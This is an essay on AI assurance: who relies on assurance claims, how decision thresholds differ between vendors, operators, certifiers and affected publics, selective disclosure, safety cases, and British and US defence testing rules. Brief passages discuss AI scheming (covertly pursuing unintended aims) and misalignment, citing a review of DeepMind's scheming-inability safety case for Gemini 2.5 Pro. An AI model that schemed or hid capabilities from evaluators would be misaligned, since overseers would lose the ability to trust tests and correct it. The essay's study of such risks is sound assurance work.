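# Whom AI assurance serves: operators, certifiers, vendors and affected publics

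## What an assurance claim is and who relies on it

AI assurance means producing, checking and communicating evidence that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has a stated property, such as being accurate enough for a task or safe enough to use around people. The term comes from accountancy, where an auditor examines a company's books so that investors, who will never see them, can rely on the published accounts. According to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), people in fields such as cyber security and quality management have since adapted the idea to their own work.

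Most people who have to make decisions about an AI system lack the access or knowledge to examine it themselves. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), distinguishes trust (whether people rely on a system) from trustworthiness (whether it deserves their reliance). People risk harm when they rely on an untrustworthy system and miss out on benefits when they refuse a trustworthy one. Bringing trust into line with trustworthiness requires both investigating the system and communicating the findings, because a company can test its product thoroughly without publishing anything outsiders can use.

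### Claim, argument and evidence

An assurance claim is a statement about a system that somebody has to rely on. *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary standard from ISO, IEC and IEEE, requires a claim to be true or false. The claim must also specify a property, limits on the property's values and on the uncertainty about them, and the period and conditions for which it holds. "The system is safe" only names a property, so engineers break broad claims like this into narrower ones that they can test.

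In an invented example, an army buys a tool that sorts drone images by whether they show a vehicle, so that analysts can study the ones that do and skip the rest. The vendor claims that version 3 of the tool will miss no more than 2 in every 100 images that contain a vehicle, in daylight and over open farmland, until the end of next year.

The evidence is a test in which the vendor's staff ran 5,000 images containing vehicles through the tool, and it missed 60, or 1.2 per cent. The argument is the reasoning that connects this result to the claim. Roughly, it is that the test is a fair guide to how the tool will perform in the field because the test images came from the same cameras, at the same height and over the same kind of land as the images the analysts will see. The argument also relies on people having labelled the test images correctly and on the analysts running the version that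 the vendor tested. The test must also be large enough. If the staff had used only 50 images and the tool had missed none, the result would not have supported the claim, because a tool that misses nearly 6 in 100 would still miss none in such a test about one time in twenty.

If it snows, the claim still covers the images, because the land is still farmland and the light is still daylight, but no test image had snow in it. The test result is still correct, but the argument fails because one of its premises, that the test images resemble those in use, is now false. In ISO/IEC/IEEE's vocabulary, an argument is valid if the truth of its premises would guarantee its conclusion, and sound only if the premises are also true, so this argument is no longer sound. A software update can also make a premise false.

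The claim is also limited to missed vehicles, which are what an analyst worries about. A farmer who lives under the drone's flight path would rather know how often the tool mistakes a tractor for a military truck, and the miss rate of 1.2 per cent does not measure that.

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence so that someone else can check it. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most advanced AI models, traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Car makers, healthcare organisations and the people responsible for high-rise buildings have since adopted it. The paper argues for extending it to the most advanced AI models because in some uses their failure could kill people or destroy property, which is the usual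 test of a safety-critical system.

### Model, system and organisation

Claims about AI can concern a model, a system or an organisation. A model is the part that has learned a task from data. A system is the product people use, which contains one or more models. The UK government gives GPT-4 as an example of a model and ChatGPT, which used it, as an example of a system. The organisation around the system includes its staff, its procedures and its way of dividing blame when something goes wrong.

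In the drone case, the model is the image classifier. The system also includes the cameras, the data link and the screen that shows the two piles. An assessor examining the organisation would ask how the vendor approves updates, or who handles fault reports from analysts. Good results for one of these apply to the others only with further argument. An excellent classifier is of little use if the screen hides its doubtful cases, and a company with good procedures can still sell a poor classifier. This matters when reading certificates because the best-known certifiable AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is a management system standard, which covers how an organisation runs its processes and sets no level of performance for a product.

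*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element is of little use to somebody who wants to know that the pot is electrically safe. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical military example of the same gap. A security team checks a robot for familiar software flaws, and a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both do their jobs and are satisfied, but neither notices that a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously.

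### Who does the assessing

Standards bodies classify assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing being assessed. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for showing that something meets stated requirements, defines three types. In a first-party assessment, the maker or provider checks its own product. In a second-party assessment, someone with a user's interest in the product, typically the customer, checks it. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

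The vendor's own test of the drone tool is a first-party assessment, the army's trials before purchase are second-party, and a test by an outside laboratory with no stake in either side would be third-party. Work by a consultant who acts on the vendor's behalf and under its control is still first-party. The definition of a third party is based on control and user interest, and does not mention who pays.

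ISO/IEC list regulators and consumer groups as examples of second parties, because they represent the interests of users and the public. Most readers would not expect to find them in that category. This is the only place in the three definitions where the wider public appears, and it does so through organisations acting for it.

The same categories apply to the statements that assessors issue. A provider's own statement that its product meets the requirements is a declaration, while a third party's is a certification. Second-party statements have no separate name. Neither a declaration nor a certification is by itself a legal guarantee. CDEI argued that first- and second-party assurance will often be too weak to justify trust, given the business interests of the companies involved. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) adds that members of the public care as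 much about which organisation did the checking as about how it was done.

### Four audiences and their decisions

An audience, in this sense, is whoever must decide something on the strength of an assurance claim. CDEI's *User needs for AI assurance* (2021) lists six groups of users, from policymakers and regulators to executives, developers, frontline staff and the individuals whom a system affects. Sorting people by the decision in front of them gives a shorter list:

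- The operator is the organisation that uses the system and answers for the result. It may be a hospital, a bank or an army, and it decides whether to use the system.
- A certifier attests that a product or an organisation meets a written standard or rule. Its decision is whether to issue that attestation.
- The vendor, which develops or sells the system, decides whether to release it and how to sell it. It produces much of the evidence that everyone else relies on, and is an audience for that evidence as well.
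- The affected public consists of people who bear a system's effects without having bought, approved or chosen it. They decide whether to accept those effects, contest them or seek redress.

One piece of assurance often has to serve several of these. CDEI's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) gives the example of an employer that buys a ready-made AI recruitment tool. Both the employer and the applicants need to be able to trust the tool. The applicants had no say in the purchase and may need to know what data the developer trained it on. The amount and kind of evidence needed depend on the decision.

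The audiences also disagree about who should answer for the outcome. CDEI described a standoff in which developers and the executives who buy their tools would each like the other to be accountable. Developers may think buyers are responsible for using the tool correctly, while executives may think developers are responsible for making it work. In 2021, regulators had not yet given the guidance that would settle the matter.

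Affected people are in the weakest position. In a table of what each group contributes to showing that a system is trustworthy and what it needs in return, CDEI listed the contribution of affected individuals as "N/A". It said they need to understand enough about the use of AI in decisions about them to exercise their rights. That reasonably describes a rejected job applicant with a right of appeal, but it fits the farmer under the drone much less well, since the farmer may not know that the tool exists.

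The four audiences are roles, and one body can hold more than one of them. A government makes policy on AI and also buys, builds and uses it. The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary uses "approval authority" for whoever approves a system, which is often the buyer in a deal between two parties and may be a government body or its agent under regulation. A defence ministry can be both, buying the drone tool and then approving it under its own rules, as the British ministry does under a directive called JSP 936. Such a ministry has good access to evidence and a strong reason to want a tool that works. But the officials who want the tool in the field soon have the same employer as those who might have to refuse it, and the ministry need not show outsiders the argument for approving it.

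### Two official definitions

Governments have defined AI assurance with different beneficiaries in mind. The UK government defines it as work that "measures, evaluates and communicates" the trustworthiness of AI systems. Measuring means gathering data on how a system works, evaluating means judging its risks and effects, for example against agreed benchmarks, and communicating means sharing the findings inside and outside the organisation. The definition describes an activity and doesn't set a level of trustworthiness that a system must reach.

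The American counterpart describes assurance as a result, "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will do what its owners intend without unacceptable risk. That confidence covers the system's whole life, but only its use within a defined scope. The definition comes from Kapusta and colleagues, who work for the US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and AI Office, the research organisation MITRE and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory. Their paper proposes a framework for the department and is not binding.

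They add that a system counts as "assured" only when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the main claim about it and have accepted the case for that claim. Assurance in this sense depends heavily on who those stakeholders are. The same tool with the same test results could be assured for one command and not for another.

Viscount Camrose, the minister who signed the foreword to the British guidance, named three beneficiaries. Consumers could trust the products they buy, industry could invest with confidence, and regulators could monitor compliance while letting companies innovate quickly. His list omits people affected by a product they did not buy. The guidance mentions them later, as one of several audiences for the work of regulators and civil society groups, and in a principle that affected third parties should, where appropriate, be able to contest a harmful AI decision.

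Kapusta and colleagues start with a broader audience. They want the documents their process generates to support the confidence of everyone who must "use, interact with, or be subjected to the system", which, read literally, includes the farmer. But their procedure is narrower. A system's developers set the protocols and criteria by which stakeholders express their confidence, and an assurance plan specifies which stakeholders review the case. Nothing in the process makes the farmer one of those reviewers, and the framework sets no level of acceptable risk.

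Both governments also want assurance to speed up the adoption of AI. Kapusta and colleagues present clear requirements as a way to get AI to military users faster. British ministers treat assurance as a route to wider adoption and as a valuable industry in its own right. The UK government valued the domestic market at about £1.01 billion in 2024 and thought it could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adoption came down. A year after that forecast, *One year on*, an update from the technology trade association techUK, reported that a government-backed consortium was drafting a voluntary code of ethics for the new profession. Speeding adoption is a legitimate aim, since buyers may hesitate over a good product for lack of evidence, and assurance can supply it. But evidence that satisfies a buyer may be a poor guide to risks that fall on people other than the buyer and seller.

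That possibility is most pressing where assurance is vendor-driven, meaning that the vendor mainly decides its scope, its timing, who carries it out or what others see. CDEI warned in 2021 that many assurance services focused on the risks that most visibly threatened a company's reputation, and that companies could commission them selectively to look responsible, a practice it called ethics washing. Vendors do have their own reasons to look hard for danger, since they know their systems better than outsiders do and a serious accident would drive customers away. Those reasons are weaker for catastrophic risk, the risk of very large harm, because much of that harm would fall on people who are neither vendors nor customers. They may also be weaker for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend, because a customer may see no sign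 of it in ordinary use. Does vendor-driven assurance systematically depart from the assurance that would do most to reduce catastrophic and misalignment risk?

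## How an audience's decision determines which evidence counts

Two organisations can agree on what a test result shows and still be right to make opposite decisions about the system. An army that badly needs a tool may accept a risk that a certifier, who gains little by approving the tool, should refuse. Decision theory explains the difference and helps predict which tests a vendor will run voluntarily.

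### The acceptance threshold

Call a system sound if the assurance claim about it is true, and unsound if the claim is false. An audience that accepts a sound system gains an amount B, and one that accepts an unsound system loses an amount L. Refusing gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability that the system is unsound, accepting it is worth, on average,

(1 − p) × B − p × L

which is positive only when p is below B/(B + L). That fraction is the audience's threshold. An audience with as much to gain as to lose has a threshold of one half, and should accept any system that is more likely to be sound than not. One that would lose 99 times what it might gain should accept only when p is below 1 per cent.

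Evidence matters to an audience only if some possible result would change the audience's decision. Even a rigorous and expensive test is of no use to someone who would accept or refuse the system regardless of the result.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the drone-image tool has a 10 per cent chance of being unsound before anyone tests it. A test passes 95 per cent of sound systems, but also 20 per cent of unsound ones. The vendor gains 10 units from releasing a sound tool and loses 20 from releasing an unsound one. The army, as operator, also gains 10 but loses 100 if the tool fails. A certifier earns little from any one certificate and risks its reputation. The farmer under the flight path, who accepts the tool by not objecting to it, gains almost nothing if it is sound and could suffer badly if it is unsound.

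| Audience | B | L | Threshold | No test (p = 10%) | One pass (2.3%) | Two independent passes (0.5%) | Best of three private attempts (5.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 10 | 20 | 33% | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Operator | 10 | 100 | 9.1% | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Certifier | 1 | 49 | 2% | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| Affected public | 1 | 100 | 1% | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |

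The probabilities assume that, of 1,000 such tools, 900 are sound and 100 are unsound. In a single test, 855 sound tools and 20 unsound ones pass, so a tool that has passed has a 20 in 875 chance of being unsound, or 2.3 per cent. The army accepts that risk, but it is slightly too high for the certifier. About 812 sound tools and 4 unsound ones would also pass a second, independent test, which lowers the chance to 0.5 per cent, and everyone accepts. In the last column, the vendor tests each tool three times in private and announces a pass if any attempt succeeds. Nearly all the sound tools pass at least once, but so do about 49 of the unsound ones, so a tool with an announced pass has a 5.1 per cent chance of being unsound.

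The vendor would release the tool without a test, because the 10 per cent chance that it is unsound is well under the vendor's threshold. Only a fail would change that decision, since 64 per cent of the tools that fail (80 of 125) are unsound, so the first test does have some private value to this vendor. Releasing every tool earns it 7 units on average and releasing only those that pass earns it 8.15, so the test is worth running if it costs less than 1.15 units, including delay. If the vendor stood to lose only 5 units instead of 20, its threshold would be 67 per cent. It would then release even a tool that had failed, and would have no private reason to test.

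With the original numbers, a tool that passes the first test and fails the second has a 27 per cent chance of being unsound. The vendor would still release it, so the vendor has no private reason to run the second test, even if the test is free. But the certifier and the farmer should refuse the tool unless it also passes the second test.

A vendor may still run a test because someone else can insist on it. The army can refuse to buy an untested tool. A certifier has similar power if customers or the law require a certificate. The farmer has no purchase or certificate to withhold. Unless one of the others demands the second test on the farmer's behalf, nobody with an interest in running it has the means.

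Catastrophic losses make the problem much harder. If the possible loss were a million times the benefit, p would have to fall below about one in a million, and a tool starting at 10 per cent would need eight passes in a row. Those passes would have to be independent, but tests of the same model seldom are, because a model that wrongly passes one test may pass the next for the same reason. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they argued that DeepMind's tests of the model's stealth were less independent than a reader would assume from their number.

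### Choosing the test

A vendor that designs the test has a further advantage, even if it publishes every result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor's best plan is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants, knowing how the prosecutor designed the investigation and that half of those convictions are wrong.

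The drone vendor could do the same to the army. If every sound tool and almost 90 per cent of unsound ones pass its test, p is just under the army's threshold of 9.1 per cent. To satisfy the certifier as well, the vendor would need a test that at most 18 per cent of unsound tools pass. A vendor that can choose its own test therefore has reason to make it only as strict as required by the most demanding audience whose refusal would harm the vendor.

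### Selective disclosure

Selective disclosure means reporting favourable results and withholding the others, and it can mislead even when every statement is true. In the example, somebody who hears of one pass but not the other attempts will put p at 2.3 per cent when it is really 5.1. That error changes nobody's decision, but slightly different ones would. If the vendor made three attempts and announced two passes as though they were its only tests, the farmer would put p at 0.5 per cent and accept. The right figure is about 1.2 per cent, and the farmer should refuse. If the vendor announced a single pass from eleven private attempts, the army should refuse as well. After 27 attempts, almost any unsound tool will have passed at least once, so announcing a pass conveys practically no information.

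The figure of 27 comes from a real case. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare answers from two anonymous models. It found that the organisers had let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the best score, without announcing this policy. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. Unlike in the drone example, Meta's variants were different models, so choosing the top scorer partly means choosing a better model. The scores also measure what users like, which is a poor guide to safety. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges. Their experiments and simulations nevertheless showed that picking the best of several variants raises the published score, and they asked the organisers to publish every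 score permanently.

### Why buyers should read silence as bad news

Two economists argued in 1981 that selective disclosure should not work on sensible buyers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be silent or vague but may not lie. If the seller promises "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Buyers who reason like this pay only for the worst quality that fits the seller's statement, so any seller with something better gains by disclosing it. Economists call this unravelling, because the best sellers stop staying silent first, then the next best, and so on down.

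In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can hide any of his data but cannot falsify it. If the buyer can detect that something is missing, the salesman does best to disclose everything. If the same argument held for AI, a vendor who published no results for a dangerous capability would look as bad as one who published terrible results, and voluntary publication would give audiences what they need.

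The argument holds only if buyers can verify the results. Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can count, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. A classifier's error rate on a known set of images is fairly close to the orange count, provided that outsiders can run the classifier. A claim that a model would never sabotage its developer's work is much closer to the boast. When buyers cannot check quality directly, the seller in Grossman's account offers a warranty against some visible breakdown. A warranty suits a tool that fails often but does little damage each time. It is little help against a catastrophe, because the vendor might be unable to pay for the damage and the victims may hold no warranty.

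Buyers must also know which tests the seller has run. Milgrom admits that his model is extreme on this point, since the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggests treating the amount of data as unknown, which is the usual case in AI, but does not explore it. Suppose that half of all drone vendors run the test once, the rest never run it, and vendors announce only passes. Among silent vendors, p is 64 per cent for those that failed, 10 per cent for those that never tested, and 16 per cent overall. A buyer who cannot tell the two groups apart and has a threshold of 33 per cent would accept all their tools, including those that failed.

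Finally, buyers must pay attention and draw the right conclusion. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, model a monopolist, some of whose customers do not know that the product might have a harmful effect. The more unaware customers there are, the less likely the firm is to disclose the effect. A buyer who has never heard of scheming will not notice that a vendor has published nothing about it. Milgrom shows that if an attentive buyer can absorb only a few results, the salesman reports the few best. The buyer correctly infers that the unreported results are no better than the worst reported one, but learns less than from full disclosure.

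Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how people use such information. Participants worked on tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. With no information, they used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when they were common. Participants who saw each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, were better at avoiding poor systems, by enough to offset a doubling in their number. Those who saw both measures delegated only about 58 per cent of decisions, though the good systems were right nine times in ten. The experiment shows that people can use an honest but incomplete label. It can't show how well they interpret missing information when a seller may be hiding something, because the experimenters decided what to reveal.

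More recent theory also suggests that unravelling is fragile. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) considers sellers whose costs of disclosure differ, as they might for AI companies with trade secrets to protect. A seller may then stay silent because disclosure is costly rather than because the news is bad. The paper proves that wherever a stable pattern of partial disclosure is possible, full disclosure fails a standard test of whether it would last.

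For AI, buyers can verify some results but not others, and large operators have the resources to be attentive while most of the public does not. The assumption that most clearly fails is that buyers know which tests a vendor has run. The affected public faces a deeper difficulty, because unravelling depends on buyers punishing silence by paying less. The farmer pays nothing for the drone tool, so cannot punish the vendor's silence even after interpreting it correctly.

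### What the formula leaves out

CDEI's 2021 account of user needs describes what amount to different values of B and L. Policymakers want confidence that companies will use AI responsibly, without harming economic growth too much. Regulators want to confirm that systems comply with their rules. Executives want minimum standards and a way to manage risks to their companies. Frontline staff want to know enough about a system's compliance to use it with confidence. CDEI saw a tension between minimising risk and encouraging innovation, because these groups face the risks and benefits differently.

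Its proposed remedy was a consensus on how the groups' roles, responsibilities and interests should fit together, with a roadmap to translate between their needs. Translation can help people agree on p, but it cannot bring their thresholds together, because those depend on what each group stands to gain and lose. The standoff between developers and executives over accountability is more relevant to thresholds, because it is partly about who will bear L. If the drone vendor had to bear a loss of 100 units for an unsound tool, its threshold would fall from 33 per cent to 9.1 per cent, the same as the army's.

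The formula also overlooks the fact that not everyone can see the same evidence. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, distinguish auditors who can only query a system and see its answers (black-box access) from those who can also inspect the model's internal workings (white-box access). Others may see code, data and the developer's own test results. An auditor confined to querying can learn that a model behaved well on certain tasks, but Barrett and colleagues point out that a claim that the model lacks some dangerous capability goes beyond that evidence.

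People with access also need the expertise to use it. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) reports on a workshop about industrial machinery with experts from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies. Assessing an assurance case for AI requires knowledge of safety engineering and data science, and very few people have a strong background in both. The workshop also found no objective criteria for accepting a case, so two competent auditors might disagree about the same one. Unlike the army in the worked example, real audiences often do not know exactly what a pass means.

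Confidentiality limits what people with the right expertise can examine. Adler and Klaes want supplier, manufacturer and operator to build one connected assurance case, in which each makes its own claim. For a factory robot, the supplier might claim that an infrared sensor detects workers reliably, assuming that body heat shows through their clothes. The manufacturer's claim covers the robot's intended use, and the operator's covers its operation in a particular factory, where people may wear thick jackets. If the supplier hides its reasoning to protect trade secrets, the people most likely to notice that jackets could block the heat may never see the assumption. Withholding findings has a similar effect. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. If a company publishes only the fact that a review took place, outsiders don't learn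 what the evaluators found or whether the company dealt with it.

People may also disagree about what counts as harm, and estimating probabilities can't settle that disagreement. DeepMind's safety case claimed there would be no "severe harm" but didn't define the term, and DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. Barrett and colleagues replied that the developer must still say what its claim covers. They defined severe harm as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

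The definition of severe harm affects the argument. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. The reviewers offered two counter-examples. In the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. The Knight Capital trading error of 2012 cost more than $460 million, which is below the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold for severe harm.

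### Leveson's objection to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to safety cases in principle. In her slides *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that people can always find arguments and evidence that a system is safe, even when it is dangerous. People who set out to prove a system safe look for evidence that it is and interpret what they find accordingly, a habit psychologists call confirmation bias. She concludes that certifiers should not base their decisions on an argument for safety.

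In terms of the threshold, her objection means that if a developer can write an equally persuasive case for an unsound system as for a sound one, reading the case should not change p, however long and careful it is. This matters more now that, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* observes, leading AI developers have made safety cases part of their safety policies.

Leveson's alternative is to begin with the ways a system could become unsafe and design against them. In a mailing-list thread titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) added that a process laid down in advance avoids the bias because the developer does not choose what to show the regulator. A participant in another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, disagreed, writing that companies present the same evidence for the same equipment under both kinds of regime and that assessors show no systematic bias in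 either. The participant also thought that written standards could create biases of their own, citing the weak evidence that one standard requires for reusing old software. This is one practitioner's experience, but it casts doubt on the idea that a fixed process avoids bias.

Both sides cite the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called the aircraft's safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Leveson reads the inquiry as placing primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) quotes the inquiry's finding that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss. That finding favours Hawkins's reading, but it doesn't show how often engineers under commercial or political pressure will prepare a safety case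 properly.

Defenders of safety cases largely accept the charge of bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call it credible but reject other criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only after finishing the system. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want developers to search vigorously for defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, and to record how they dealt with each. Hawkins builds this search into every stage of writing the case. In an insulin pump example, the developers list three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. They then challenge their own list, find from experience with earlier pumps that patients can be allergic to the materials, and add allergic reaction as a fourth hazard. An independent reviewer examines the case afterwards.

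The method should make it harder to write a persuasive case for an unsound system, which is necessary for the case to change p. But the developers still choose most of the challenges and decide which deserve an answer. Hobbs (2015) is less hopeful in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, citing research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

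Barrett and colleagues combined the two approaches by starting from a safety case that DeepMind had written and published and, following Leveson's advice, setting out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on it. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked expert-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack it in deployment. Some of the gaps they found may be covered in documents that DeepMind had not published. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, so they held it to the standard required for a deployment decision.

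## Operators and military buyers

An operator needs evidence about its own use of a system. The army in the drone example will fly particular cameras over particular terrain, its analysts will be tired and short of time, and an enemy may try to fool the tool. A test in the vendor's laboratory covers little of that. Unlike most customers, though, an army can write its demands into a contract, run trials on its own ranges and refuse delivery. British and American defence guidance relies on these powers to obtain evidence about a particular use. How much of that evidence an army collects depends on how rushed its commanders are.

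### What the British directive requires

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to every British defence project that includes AI. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. Its central principle is that the confidence a team seeks in an AI system should match the ethical, safety, security and mission risk of what the system does. For example, a tool that schedules vehicle repairs needs less evidence than one that helps to choose targets. The ministry must not adopt an AI system if ordinary assurance methods work so poorly on it that too much uncertainty remains.

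The directive leaves much of the judgement about adequacy to the risk owner, the person who answers for a risk. Before anyone reuses an existing model, the risk owner must be satisfied that they know enough about its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses to understand the risk of using it. This suits an operator, because the risk owner is well placed to know how badly a unit needs the tool and how serious a failure would be. The directive sets no numerical limit for risk owners to apply.

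Much of the technical evidence concerns the operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is meant to work and has been shown to work. For the drone tool, these are daylight and open farmland. Teams must test across the whole domain, including its edges, such as dusk or the border of a wood. They must also show that the AI behaves safely outside it. The drone tool, for example, might have to recognise that a snowy image is unusual and pass it to an analyst.

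In war, an enemy may deliberately push a system outside its domain. The directive calls for teams to consider whether the system should then "fail safe" (roughly, stop) or "fail operational" (carry on in a reduced form). A bomb-disposal robot can often stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot.

JSP 936 also requires three separate sets of data. Developers train the model on training data and use test data to judge when it has learned enough. A separate team then checks the model on verification data. The third set is necessary because if developers adjust a model until it does well on the test data, its score partly reflects those adjustments. The ministry recommends collecting the verification data separately where possible. If developers split a single collection that had no photographs of vehicles under trees, all three sets would have the same gap.

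Testing continues after delivery. When a supplier updates a model, the team must test its old abilities as well as its new ones, because retraining can make a model lose a skill. Once the system is in service, the team must monitor its performance and check that operating conditions still match those for which it was approved.

The directive requires the same confidence in AI that the ministry buys as in AI that it builds. Teams must require suppliers to show that they have suitable people, processes and experience. A supplier that builds on someone else's software or data must explain why this does not undermine confidence in the result. The origin of all training and test data must also be documented, which is difficult for large commercial language models because their developers seldom disclose their training data in full. The directive states only that contracts "should consider" access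 to data and algorithms over the life of the product. If a supplier's evidence falls short, the ministry's teams may have to set up their own assurance capabilities.

If AI replaces a person or an older system, the directive says the team may also be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before. The ministry's example is route planning, where the risk of failure should be no greater than when a human planned the route. This is a sensible standard for an operator, who has to choose between real alternatives, and it avoids rejecting a tool for faults that people share.

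But an average error rate doesn't show whether errors happen together. Suppose analysts miss 3 vehicles in 100 and the drone tool misses 1.2. Analysts working separately will often miss different vehicles, while every copy of the tool is likely to miss the same ones. An enemy who finds a paint pattern that fools the tool could hide a whole convoy from every unit that uses it. A sound comparison would have to include the size of the worst failures and how likely they are to happen together.

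The directive gives people outside the armed forces a small role. A footnote on the design of human–AI teams includes people affected by a system among its "users", and project teams must identify users' needs and involve users in testing. As in the American framework, this covers the farmer under the drone's flight path, but the directive does not explain how a project team would involve a farmer in a war zone.

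### British practice

The ministry's cover note describes JSP 936 as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools that teams would need to comply were still in development. Teams that cannot meet a requirement are to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Alan Turing Institute supported by Imperial College London, gives some idea of how much work remains. It draws on 15 interviews with officials and industry providers between August and October 2025.

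Interviewees said that defence had "pockets of excellence" in testing and legal review but described its AI assurance as "nascent" and "not mature". The ministry lacks technical staff, secure computing and data infrastructure, and its approaches vary because it is so large. One interviewee said that colleagues saw assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem" and valued it less than delivery. In some organisations nobody had properly mapped the levels of risk, so staff did not know how much assurance a given system needed. This is a serious problem because the directive's main principle is to match assurance to risk.

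Outside help is hard to arrange because much of the work is secret. An interviewee from policing complained that an organisation that cannot tell the whole market what it needs may keep returning to the few companies that have already passed its vetting. Several interviewees nevertheless called outside providers "critical" to defence, which cannot do all the work itself. One wanted the government to set the criteria and thresholds, contractors to produce evidence that the system meets them, and the government to check the finished system with its own staff or an independent tester.

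The intelligence agencies seem to be further ahead. Karner and colleagues attribute this to their adopting AI early, when they had the skills to build their own assurance and there was little to buy. At GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, a tool called Bailo stores a description of each model, which must pass a technical review and a policy review. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common any of these problems are. The study also aimed to find ways to expand the assurance market, though officials had little to gain from describing their own organisations as immature.

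### The Nimrod safety case

More staff and better tools alone would not have saved the Nimrod aircraft lost in 2006, an accident that both sides of the argument over safety cases cite. The aircraft caught fire minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Investigators concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe in a compartment beside the wing. The danger came from the design and later modifications, and had existed for decades.

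Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared a safety case for the Nimrod. On paper, the aircraft also had assessments by its customer, a project team in the Ministry of Defence, and by an independent adviser, the testing company QinetiQ. The safety case covered the compartment where the fire began but rated a fuel leak there as improbable, although Nimrods were leaking fuel dozens of times a year.

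Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified" while giving its customer the impression that the work was complete. The project team failed to check the work properly, and QinetiQ supported its approval. Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a shared belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise to confirm that belief.

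Everyone involved thought a serious fault so unlikely that they hardly looked for evidence of one. The contractor wanted to finish the job and be paid, and the project team wanted a completed document, so neither had much reason to reopen the question. The ministry as a whole had a great deal to lose from an unsafe aircraft, but the people who accepted the safety case did not fly in it.

### American testing rules

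American law deals with part of this problem by generally barring the contractor's employees from helping to run operational testing, the final test that major weapon programmes must pass. In this testing, typical military users try the weapon under realistic combat conditions. The Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the tests and reports to Congress. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a manual, DoDM 5000.101, on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

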